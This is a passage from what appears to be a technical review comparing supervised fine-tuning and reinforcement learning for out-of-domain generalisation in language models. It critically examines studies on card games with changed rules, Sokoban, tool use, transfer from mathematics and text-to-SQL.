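Jin and colleagues confirmed that RL beats the final SFT checkpoint, but they also found that an earlier SFT checkpoint beat both. They tested the model throughout SFT and started RL from many of the saved checkpoints. Jin's earlier paper, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for text cards. With the same Llama model Chu and colleagues used, accuracy under the new values peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end, and RL then raised it to 15.4%. Accuracy under the old values rose throughout SFT.

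Their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO show how much the starting point matters. They ran RL from 16 SFT checkpoints, numbered 100 to 1,600:

| SFT checkpoint | Old values, before RL | Old values, after RL | New values, before RL | New values, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 20.6% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 400 | 32.5% | 33.3% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 47.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
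| 1,100 | 57.3% | 63.3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,300 | 60.7% | 57.3% | 18.0% | 8.6% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 73.1% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

RL raised accuracy under the new values when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the other eight. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, but eight gains in a row followed by five losses probably are not. Starting from the last checkpoint, RL improved the model under the old rule and made it worse under the new one, as SFT does according to the slogan. Jin and colleagues suggest that RL needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn from. In their main Llama experiment, RL helped when the SFT model solved between about 40% and 80% of hands under the old rule.

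However, the researchers picked the best SFT checkpoint by its out-of-domain score, which probably makes it look better than it is. A developer with only in-domain data could not have found it, since the in-domain loss kept falling after the out-of-domain score peaked. The results still show that the size of RL's advantage depends on when SFT stops, but not which feature of the training caused the out-of-domain decline.

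### The fake environment

In October 2025, Lin and colleagues proposed that the cause was the training prompt. Besides the card game, they used the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their SFT data was 3,981 positions on a 6 × 6 board with one box, each paired with the next move found by a search program. Every training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts used numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead, such as an asterisk for "up". Success with the new names rose briefly at the start of training and then fell to zero.

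Lin and colleagues suggest that SFT taught the model to use the parts of the prompt that vary, such as the board, and to ignore the parts that never change. To test the idea, the researchers scored answers to the new prompts by the old rule, as they also did in the card game. They call this a fake environment, and in Sokoban it works as follows:

1. The prompt states that 1 means up, 2 means down, 3 means left and 4 means right, and shows a board on which the player should move left.
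2. The model gives its answer.
3. The ordinary test accepts only "3".
4. The fake environment accepts only "left".

A model that follows the prompt passes the ordinary test and fails in the fake environment. One that picks the right move but still uses the old names fails the ordinary test and passes in the fake environment, and one that can no longer play fails both. After SFT on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the usual names, none with any of the new names and 93% in the fake environment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 92%, 0% and 90%. Both models could therefore still play Sokoban, and their answers were wrong only because they used the old names.

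The fake environment shows what kind of error the model makes, but not that the fixed prompt caused it. SFT might instead have weakened the model's ability to follow instructions in general. A more direct test would change the training prompts but keep the training method the same.

### Varying the training prompt

For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues picked four random words, stated in the prompt which move each one meant, and used those words in the reference answer. Because the words changed with every example, a model could no longer do well by memorising them. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with three scores for renamed moves (letters, numbers and symbols) and three for harder puzzles (a 10 × 10 board, a second box, and both together).

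| Training | Usual puzzles | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed prompt | 98% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 64%, 35%, 19% | 93% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 92%, 89%, 84% | 53%, 33%, 9% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning, fixed prompt | 100% | 73%, 80%, 22% | 53%, 57%, 28% | 3% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97%, 98%, 100% | 74%, 58%, 40% | 0% |
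| RL | 90% | 76%, 69%, 55% | 34%, 36%, 10% | 0% |

SFT on answers alone had failed completely on renamed moves. With varied prompts, it succeeded between 84% and 92% of the time, and its success in the fake environment fell from 93% to zero. The loss function had not changed, so this is strong evidence against the claim by Chu and colleagues that memorisation is inherent in SFT. They had also trained on more varied SFT data, but they kept the rule fixed, so a model could still ignore it.

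A fixed prompt does not make the shortcut inevitable, though. Lin and colleagues also ran SFT with the fixed Sokoban prompt and a penalty on the squared distance between the model's weights and those of the base model. With the strongest penalty, Llama scored 48%, 62% and 67% on the renamed moves and zero in the fake environment. Its success on the usual puzzles fell from 92% to 77%. The collapse therefore seems to depend both on a prompt that gives the model no reason to read the rule and on training that moves the model far from its starting point. (The researchers also tried a KL penalty, but two of the three Sokoban rows for it are identical for both models, which looks like a copying error.)

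In the card game, the varied prompts gave the face cards values such as 8, 9, or 7, 8 and 9. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Old values | All 5 | All 7 | All 12 | 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed prompt | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 72% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
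| SFT on reasoning, fixed prompt | 96% | 91% | 93% | 83% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 93% | 90% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 83% | 72% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

Varied prompts solved most of the problem when the new values were 5 or 7. They made little difference when the values were 11, 12 and 13, the rule Chu and colleagues had used as their test, raising Llama only from zero to 6% and Qwen from 6% to 7%. Lin and colleagues nevertheless say that prompt diversity resolves the failures reported in that study. Chu and colleagues' test also involves numbers above 10, which the varied prompts gave the models no practice with.

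Qwen's card-game results also fit the explanation poorly. Its answers almost never followed the old rule, so it did not have the habit that varied prompts are supposed to break. Yet varied prompts raised its score from 23% to 71% when face cards counted as 5, and from 61% to 78% under the old rule. Varied prompts can evidently help for reasons other than removing a shortcut. Perhaps seeing a wider range of values made Qwen better at the arithmetic itself.

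### Harder instances and written reasoning

Being able to follow renamed instructions did not help the models solve harder puzzles. On the 10 × 10 Sokoban board with two boxes, Qwen's success rate fell from 19% to 9% when varied prompts replaced the fixed one. Llama's rose from 8% to 12% on the same board but fell on the other two harder versions. In the card game, models trained with SFT on answers alone succeeded at most 4% of the time with larger numbers or a fifth card, whichever prompts were used. A model trained only on final formulas may have learned which formulas go with which hands without learning how to find new ones.

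SFT on worked reasoning brought a much larger improvement. Llama's success rate on hands with numbers from 14 to 19 rose from 2% to 80%, even though the training hands never contained them. On the hardest Sokoban boards, Qwen's success rate rose from 19% to 28%, and to 40% when training combined worked reasoning with varied prompts. Five-card hands remained difficult, and for Llama, RL did best on them.

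Reasoning also changed how the models handled new rules. In the card game, one reasoning model was trained only on prompts that set J, Q and K at 10. Always counting face cards as 10 would have worked in training, yet the model solved 91% of hands with face cards at 5. This is probably because the worked solutions copy the card values from the prompt before calculating, so predicting those tokens trains the model to look the values up. In Sokoban, the same kind of training was less reliable. With a fixed prompt, Qwen reached only 22% on moves named by symbols, and Llama still succeeded in 32% of cases in the fake environment. Varying the prompts as well raised both models to at least 95% on every renamed version.

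### How well the rebuttal holds up

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with varied prompts and written reasoning can match or surpass RL. But to get that reasoning, they trained Qwen3-8B with RL on each task, sampled 16 solutions to every question and kept the correct ones. This method is useful in practice because one RL-trained model can supply data for many others, but the result doesn't show that SFT could have done as well without RL at any stage. Running SFT on solutions from Qwen3-8B before its RL training would show how much that training contributed.

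The RL baseline in Sokoban was also weak. Llama solved only 43% of the usual puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on reasoning, so its low scores on renamed moves provide little evidence about transfer. The reward may be partly responsible, because it gave full credit only for the move that the search program had chosen, even though a position often has several equally good moves. This removed one advantage of RL, which is that it can reward any correct answer.

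The card game allows a fairer comparison, because RL reached more than 90% under the old rule with both models. SFT on reasoning used the same fixed prompt as RL and scored higher on every version of the game except five cards with Llama. In Sokoban with Qwen, where RL also learned the task well, RL was slightly ahead on letters and far ahead on symbols (55% against 22%), while SFT was ahead on numbers. Neither method is consistently better in these results when the models write out their reasoning. The best SFT models combined reasoning with varied prompts, and they should be compared with RL that also uses varied prompts, but the RL models here were trained without them.

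Another weakness is that Lin and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests, including the out-of-domain ones. This could easily add a few points to a score and change the order of two methods with similar scores. It can't explain a rise from zero to about 90% on renamed moves, or the matching fall in the fake environment, whose scores they left out of the average. The evidence for the fixed-prompt shortcut is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of SFT and RL.

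The researchers note that they tested only two tasks and two base models. Both tasks have short, exact rules that a program can rename at will. In many practical tasks, the constant part of the prompt is a page of policy or a description of a role, and it isn't obvious how to vary that text and still produce correct reference answers.

The fixed prompt also doesn't explain why Chu and colleagues' RL copy got better under the new rule while their SFT copy got worse, since the RL copy needed to read the rule no more than the SFT copy did during training. Written reasoning could explain such a difference in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but Chu and colleagues asked both copies for the same short answer format. The longer SFT training and the smaller change that RL usually makes to a model may each account for some of the difference.

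### Changed rules in other tasks

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to models that use software tools. The researchers used SFT to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call tools and GRPO to train another, with similar amounts of computation. The tasks involved looking up places and doing calculations. The researchers used 6,050 training examples and 880 test examples, and the training data included none of the kinds of change used in the tests.

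Several of their tests separate a tool's name from its function. One replaces the name with a random identifier, so the model has to choose the tool by its description. Another keeps a familiar name but changes the description to forbid the tool's use. A third resembles the card game's new values. A tool that multiplied by 0.5 in training multiplies by 0.1 in the test, and the change appears only in the description.

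Lv and colleagues report that both copies did worse when the tools changed. The SFT copy relied more on memorised names, while the RL copy was better at matching tools to their descriptions but had trouble recognising tasks that no available tool could solve. Both copies trained with the same fixed names, so here too a constant prompt can't fully explain the difference between the methods. The proposed remedy still resembles prompt diversity. The researchers add noise to the tool names in the SFT data and include unexpected tool responses, and they report that the model then copes better with changes.

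When a rule is reworded rather than changed, training on a fixed prompt can make a model's judgements more consistent. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using a single instruction for each model throughout training. Choi then measured the standard deviation of each model's scores across paraphrases of that instruction. SFT reduced this spread by about 54–71% for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. There was no reliable change for the 8-billion-parameter model, which was already less sensitive to wording.

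A smaller spread may mean that the model understands the task better, but a model that ignored the instruction would have no spread. Ignoring the instructions doesn't lower a model's score if they all mean the same thing, so a test with paraphrases can't detect the fixed-prompt shortcut and may even reward it. In Choi's task, reversing the two labels in the instruction, so that "Relevant" meant irrelevant, would distinguish a model that reads the instruction from one that doesn't.

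Training on many rules doesn't guarantee that a model will apply a new one. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) fine-tuned a model to predict what happens to a player crossing a frozen lake with holes in it. The model was trained on 15 variants of the game's rules and tested on five others. Under four of the new rules, it correctly predicted the outcome and the reason for it in 94%, 99%, 76% and 59% of cases. The fifth rule required the game to skip the player's next action. The model explained this correctly in 71% of cases, but never skipped the action when it simulated the game.

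## From mathematics to other subjects

In a second common design, researchers train a model on mathematics alone and test it on science, programming, planning, general knowledge and following instructions. Mathematics is convenient for RL because a program can check the final answer. Changing the subject is a larger shift than changing a rule, since the kind of reasoning and the expected form of the answer may change along with the content.

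### A survey of released models

In July 2025, Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. They used four mathematics benchmarks, four for other kinds of reasoning and four "non-reasoning" benchmarks, which test skills such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage. For each model, they calculated their transferability index, which divides the model's average relative gain on other tasks by its gain in mathematics.

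On the non-reasoning tasks, the index was negative for all nine listed SFT models, ranging from −3.1 to −166.3, and positive for five of the six RL models. On the other reasoning tasks, it was positive for every RL model and all but one SFT model. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuning method predicts transfer better than model size or family does.

However, the models also had different starting points. All six RL models began as pretrained models without instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which had more skill to lose on the tasks in question. The table gives scores before and after training for four of them. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, HaluEval tests whether it recognises false statements, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

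| Model | Method | Instruction-tuned at the start | AIME 2024 | IFEval | HaluEval | Index, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | Yes | 12.0 → 56.3 | 80.0 → 47.7 | 64.6 → 0.1 | −34.6 |
| SimpleRL-7B | RL | No | 3.3 → 15.7 | 47.4 → 48.4 | 17.2 → 28.9 | +11.4 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | Yes | 16.7 → 56.7 | 79.1 → 75.9 | 77.5 → 71.2 | −6.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | No | 10.7 → 57.0 | 83.8 → 59.8 | 52.1 → 25.5 | −6.8 |

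The two smaller models finished with nearly the same IFEval score, although one had fallen by 32 points and the other had risen by one. The SFT model had also learned far more mathematics. The two larger models ended up equally good at AIME, but the RL model lost much more on both other tests. Their indices are almost identical only because DAPO-Qwen-32B had the larger relative gain in mathematics.

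The highest non-reasoning index in the survey, +104.5, belongs to an RL model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 on one benchmark and from 1.1 to 2.1 on another, and fell slightly on the other two. Many SFT reasoning models in the survey are poor at everyday tasks, but the survey doesn't establish that SFT is the cause, because released models also differ in their training questions, the length of their training and the source of their reference answers.

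### One base model and one set of questions

To remove most of these differences, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. One SFT copy learned from solutions with long reasoning and another from solutions without it. The researchers trained the RL copy using GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

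| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
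| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

This is much better evidence than the survey. RL improved on the base model in every row, while both SFT copies got worse at programming, healthcare questions and all four non-reasoning tasks. SFT with long reasoning came close to RL in mathematics, so unequal progress in mathematics can't easily explain the difference on other tasks.

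The two methods still did not train on the same amount of data. Both went through the problems about one and a half times, but RL sampled 16 answers to each problem on every pass, or about 1.15 million in all, while SFT had one teacher solution per problem. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL's.

Some of the drops in score after SFT may also reflect the form of the answers. Huan and colleagues also tested the finished Qwen3-14B, an instruction-tuned model that can answer with or without long reasoning. With long reasoning, it scored 42.9 on IFEval and 5.5 on HaluEval, much like the SFT copies. Without it, the model scored 90.5 and 70.7. The weights were the same in both cases, so the low scores did not mean that the model lacked the skills.

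One printed example shows how this can happen. The prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to repeat the request first, with nothing before it. The SFT model breaks the instruction by starting with reasoning about the request, then loops through more than 3,000 repetitive tokens and never writes the email. The RL model repeats the request and writes the email. The SFT model's answer is a failure, but it isn't evidence that the model has lost the ability to write an email. Long reasoning can't explain all the losses either, since the SFT copy trained without long reasoning did equally badly on IFEval and HaluEval.

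A second comparison used 232,000 questions from several subjects, including chemistry and business. Huan and colleagues ran SFT on the same pretrained model and compared the result with General-Reasoner, an existing RL model. The IFEval score fell from 69.2 to 31.7 after SFT but rose to 72.0 after RL. The wider range of subjects evidently did not prevent the drop after SFT. Scores on MC-TACO fell for both models, to 49.4 after SFT and 51.2 after RL.

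### How far each method moved the model

Huan and colleagues also compared the trained copies' activations with the base model's. At each layer, they reduced the activations to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They then measured how far the average position had moved from the base model's. On mathematics, the distance was 19.2 for SFT with long reasoning, 21.4 for SFT without it and 8.5 for RL.

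They interpret a small shift as a sign that general abilities have survived, but the size of the shift is evidently a poor guide to how much skill a model has lost. On the non-reasoning tasks, the shift was 38.2 for SFT with long reasoning and 36.9 for RL, yet the average scores were 21.1 and 53.2. In the survey, LIMO-32B and another SFT model, S1.1-32B, both shifted by 7.5 on these tasks, but their indices were −6.7 and −36.8.

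The researchers also had a trained model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token at that point. A token that the base model ranked fourth counted as a shift of three places. The average shift was 0.98 places for RL and 10.6 for SFT without long reasoning. KL divergence from the base model on IFEval prompts was also lower for RL, at 0.019 compared with 0.283 for the same SFT model.

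In a puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens had shifted in the RL answer, most of them ordinary words such as "define" and "add". In the SFT answer, 390 had shifted, including many repetitions of "wait" and "alternatively". The raw counts exaggerate the difference because the SFT answer was much longer, but the words show that the SFT model had adopted its teacher's style. It also used that style in the email, where it didn't help. A small change could explain why RL preserved old skills, but not why it raised the CoQA score from 10.0 to 28.2.

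### Studies in which RL transfers little

A month earlier, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, had reached a much less favourable conclusion about RL. They compared 18 released RL models with their base models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training subjects.

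These averages depend heavily on a few models that could barely produce a readable answer before RL. One 7-billion-parameter programming model scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and 76.8% after RL. A smaller model from the same family scored 67.3% without any RL, so the larger one could presumably already write such programs before RL. Without the three models from this family, the average in-domain gain falls to 0.2 points and the average out-of-domain loss grows to 4.1 points. A model that learns little in training has little to transfer, and eight of the 18 models got worse in the subjects they were trained on.

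The averaging method also affects the reported result. After RL, the same 7-billion-parameter model improved on six of the nine benchmarks outside programming, rising from 11.4% to 80.1% on GSM8K. Yet Hu and colleagues report an out-of-domain loss of 23.3 points. They weight each benchmark by its number of questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 17.5% on LegalBench, which evidently has a great many questions.

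They therefore also ran their own experiments. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long reasoning and trained three copies with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from one subject area. None of the copies improved significantly outside its area. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. The gap between mathematics and the other subjects widened from 2.1 points after 100 steps to 6.2 after 1,200.

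Training on mathematics slightly improved several programming scores, such as LiveCodeBench (17.5% to 20.3%), and left LegalBench almost unchanged, but accuracy on finance questions fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved in mathematics but lost accuracy on four of the five knowledge benchmarks, most of all on finance questions (52.0% to 41.4%). Its training reward had risen by 71%, but what it learned was apparently not what those tests required.

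The researchers repeated the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which made statistically significant gains of 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. They still count this run as support for their conclusion, because the gap between the two gains was about as large as before. But a gap of that size doesn't show that training on mathematics made the model worse at other things, because it can also arise when training helps both but helps mathematics more.

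In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues tested whether larger models transfer more. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, repeating each configuration three times. Larger models learned the mathematics more efficiently, and accuracy also improved on mathematics benchmarks outside the training set, from easy school problems to AIME. But gains in programming and science were marginal, and the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, which involve working out from a list of clues who lives in which house and owns which pet.

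Hu et al. and Tan et al. studied only RL. Their results are evidence against the claim that RL on mathematics generally improves other skills, but they do not show whether SFT would have done worse.

### The same problems with two model families

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, returned to the comparison between the two methods. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on nearly the same mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had used, and did the same with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. For SFT, both models learned from 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B. These are the scores on ten of the 18 benchmarks:

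| Benchmark | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after SFT | Qwen3 after RL | Gemma before | Gemma after SFT | Gemma after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| Science | 42.2 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
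| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

RL moved the two models in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Noise alone would produce about seven such disagreements, so the count is weak evidence that RL affects the models differently. Some of the differences could well be chance. ToolUse, for example, probably has 97 questions, since all its scores are multiples of 1/97, and a score near 40% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 5 points. The gaps between the models are larger on planning (+11.8 for Qwen3, −4.3 for Gemma) and on common sense about time (+13.5 and −8.4).

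The effect of SFT also depended on the model. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks, whereas Qwen3 improved on four, including a gain of 13.7 points in graduate science, well above what RL achieved. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher, a Qwen3 model, whose solutions should suit another Qwen3 model better than Gemma. That is plausible, but Gemma had also been instruction-tuned already, so it had more ability to lose. Training Gemma with SFT on solutions by a larger Gemma model would help separate the two explanations.

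The results for Qwen3 also differ from those of Huan and colleagues, despite the same base model and much the same data. RL lowered the IFEval and HaluEval scores, which it had raised slightly in the earlier study. The RL-trained model scored only 33.1 on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7 in that study. The base model scored 54.3 on ACPBench instead of 10.7, so most of the improvement in planning that Huan and colleagues measured probably came from how they tested the base model.

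Scores of exactly zero after SFT are another warning, because a model that had only become worse at science would still get some answers right. Cheng and colleagues ran the SFT models with long reasoning switched on but limited answers on Science and ToolUse to 4,096 tokens, so many responses may have been cut off before the final answer.

Two of the benchmarks avoid this problem because the model writes nothing, and the researchers only compare the probabilities it assigns to the given options. Qwen3's scores on both rose after SFT, from 36.1 to 36.4 on the healthcare exams and from 50.0 to 66.7 on MC-TACO. Gemma lost accuracy on both, but on MC-TACO it lost nearly as much after RL (8.4 points) as after SFT (9.1). Much of the collapse on the other benchmarks may therefore come from how the SFT models respond rather than from lost knowledge.

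### A shift in strategies

Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results of RL to a change in how often a model uses each strategy. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from Qwen3 before RL with 16 after it. A language model grouped the answers by their main idea, such as checking every case or deriving a formula. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

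About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. RL did not necessarily create these strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

Their mathematical model separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Suppose that the model carries out any suitable strategy perfectly. After long RL training with a vanishing KL penalty, its chance of success on a new question is

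success = p₀(S ∩ M) / p₀(S)

Here M is the set of strategies that work on the new question, and S is the set that training favoured most on questions the model treats as similar. The function p₀ gives the probability that the base model picks a strategy from a set. Suppose the base model uses algebra 60% of the time, checks every case 30% of the time and draws an analogy 10% of the time. Only checking every case works on the new question, so the base model's success rate is 30%. If training favoured algebra and case-checking equally, the rate becomes 0.3/0.9, or 33%. The rate becomes 100% if training favoured only case-checking, and zero if training favoured only algebra.

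In this account, RL strengthens every strategy that earns a reward, while SFT strengthens only those in the reference answers. If the reference answers always used algebra, SFT could suppress case-checking even on problems where it would also have worked. Transfer would then depend on the training questions, the new task and the base model, which fits the varied results.

The explanation is hard to refute because the researchers did not measure in advance which strategies each benchmark needs. The proof assumes that the model represents different training questions in unrelated ways. A stronger test would be to use the base model's answers to predict, before any training, which benchmarks will improve.

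### What could reconcile the results

Hu and colleagues favour similar reasoning as the explanation. To measure the similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark questions and GPT-4o label each step of the reasoning by type, such as planning, setting up, calculating or checking. They compared how often each type occurred in different subjects using the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge questions.

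This order fits their finding that RL on mathematics helps more with programming than with law or medicine. But the divergence is the same in both directions, whereas training on knowledge questions improved mathematics and training on mathematics did not improve knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the looser reasoning in knowledge questions includes the skills that mathematics needs, but the divergence doesn't test this. The labels are also broad, since a step in a calculation and a step in a legal argument could both count as carrying out the method.

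With some base models, the pattern can even reverse, so that training on mathematics helps a less similar subject and harms a more similar one. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, its accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its accuracy on MBPP, a programming benchmark, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems can hardly have taught the model so much medicine, so it probably became better at working through a question and stating a final answer.

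Whether RL on mathematics helps in other subjects seems to depend partly on the starting checkpoint. A model fresh from pretraining may be able to solve a problem but fail to finish its answer or put it in a readable form. RL on mathematics rewards finished, readable answers, which also helps in other subjects. Huan and colleagues started from such a model and found broad gains, whereas Hu and colleagues started their main runs from one that had already learned to reason at length, and found almost none. But the starting point can't explain everything, because DAPO-Qwen-32B also began as a purely pretrained model and lost 24 points on IFEval. Cheng and colleagues also saw losses on IFEval, with the same base model that Huan and colleagues used.

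RL's advantage over SFT is more consistent than the size of its gains. Cheng and colleagues' RL models outscored their SFT models in 26 of 28 cases across the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and both model families. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in both of their comparisons. These experiments support the claim that RL on mathematics damages other skills less than SFT on a teacher's solutions, at least in the way models answer. They give much weaker support to the claim that RL on mathematics improves a model in other subjects.

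Running both methods from the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of one model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the starting point. The tests would need to allow long answers and count unreadable ones separately.

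## Database queries, biology and other applied tasks

Text-to-SQL is a better test of practical transfer than a card game, because much of its difficulty comes from unfamiliar schemas and query templates. If RL teaches a model to read the rules and SFT teaches it to recall them, the RL-trained model should do better on a new database.

### A schema shortcut in one query

Suppose every shop database in the training data has a table called `orders`, with the price paid in a column called `amount`. The question "How much has customer 17 spent?" then always leads to this query:

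`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17`

A model could learn to write `SUM(amount)` for any question about spending, without reading the schema. Now suppose a new shop uses `amount` for the number of items and `unit_price` for the price of each. The correct query becomes:

`SELECT SUM(amount * unit_price) FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17`

The old query still runs, but the plausible number it returns is a count of items. If the new shop had no `amount` column, the query would fail with an error, which is easier to notice. Like always counting the jack as 10, the shortcut would never have hurt the model's performance in training.

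Fine-tuning seems to remove errors that make a query fail more easily than errors that let it run but return a wrong answer. In *Reward-SQL*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) classified the mistakes that Qwen3-8B made on BIRD, a text-to-SQL dataset whose development questions use databases that are not in its training set. Before fine-tuning, the model invented a table or column 96 times. After SFT and RL, and with a scoring model choosing the best of eight answers, it did so 6 times. Choosing a wrong but existing table fell less, from 100 cases to 65, as did choosing a wrong column, from 88 to 51.

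A wrong query isn't always evidence of a shortcut. In one example from the paper, an RL-trained Qwen3-8B had to write a query for the five players with the most runs per match in a season. It planned the steps correctly but joined an unnecessary table of players, which duplicated rows and inflated the totals. The model may have learned to add this join from training queries that needed it, or the error may have been an isolated mistake.

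### Reworded questions and unseen schemas

Zhang and colleagues tested several specialised models on two kinds of shift. Three variants of *Spider* reword the questions but keep schemas similar to those in training. Two other benchmarks, on scientific databases and hospital records, have entirely new schemas and vocabulary. The table shows average accuracy, the share of queries that return the right result. For the last column, each open model answered every question eight times, and its most common result was scored.

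| Model | Specialised training | Reworded questions | Unseen schemas | Unseen schemas, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | None | 65.8% | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| OmniSQL | SFT | 70.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% |
| SQL-R1 | RL | 72.9% | 44.9% | 45.3% |
| Arctic-SQL | RL | 75.1% | 44.4% | 46.4% |
| Reward-SQL | SFT, then RL | 76.4% | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | None | 66.3% | 50.2% | 50.9% |

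The specialised models score 28 to 36 points lower on unseen schemas than on reworded questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that specialised training overfits the models to particular schemas and makes them worse in other domains. But Qwen2.5-Coder, which had no such training, also scores 31 points lower, and does worse than all four specialised models on the unseen schemas. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the unseen-schema benchmarks being harder. Reward-SQL has the largest drop, but it started from Qwen3-8B, and we can't tell whether training hurt it without Qwen3-8B's own scores on these benchmarks.

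Voting raises the untrained model's score on unseen schemas by more than nine points and leaves the specialised models at most 2.3 points ahead. This suggests that their training mainly made them more consistent at producing answers that the untrained model could often find without it. On reworded questions, the specialised models still lead by four to eight points with voting.

The two pure RL models beat the SFT model by 2.0 and 2.5 points on unseen schemas, but with voting the first led by only 0.7 points and the second trailed by 0.4. The RL and SFT models also had different training data, so even the larger gaps may be unrelated to the training method.

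*Reward-SQL* compares two RL rewards, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, which scored 63.2% on BIRD. After RL that rewarded only the final result, the model scored 62.6%. After RL that also rewarded sound intermediate steps, it scored 66.0%. In another comparison in the paper, the two RL versions scored 59.6% and 61.8%, so the step reward added two to three points. RL for the final result evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement, even when the dataset stays the same.

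### Training on BIRD and testing elsewhere

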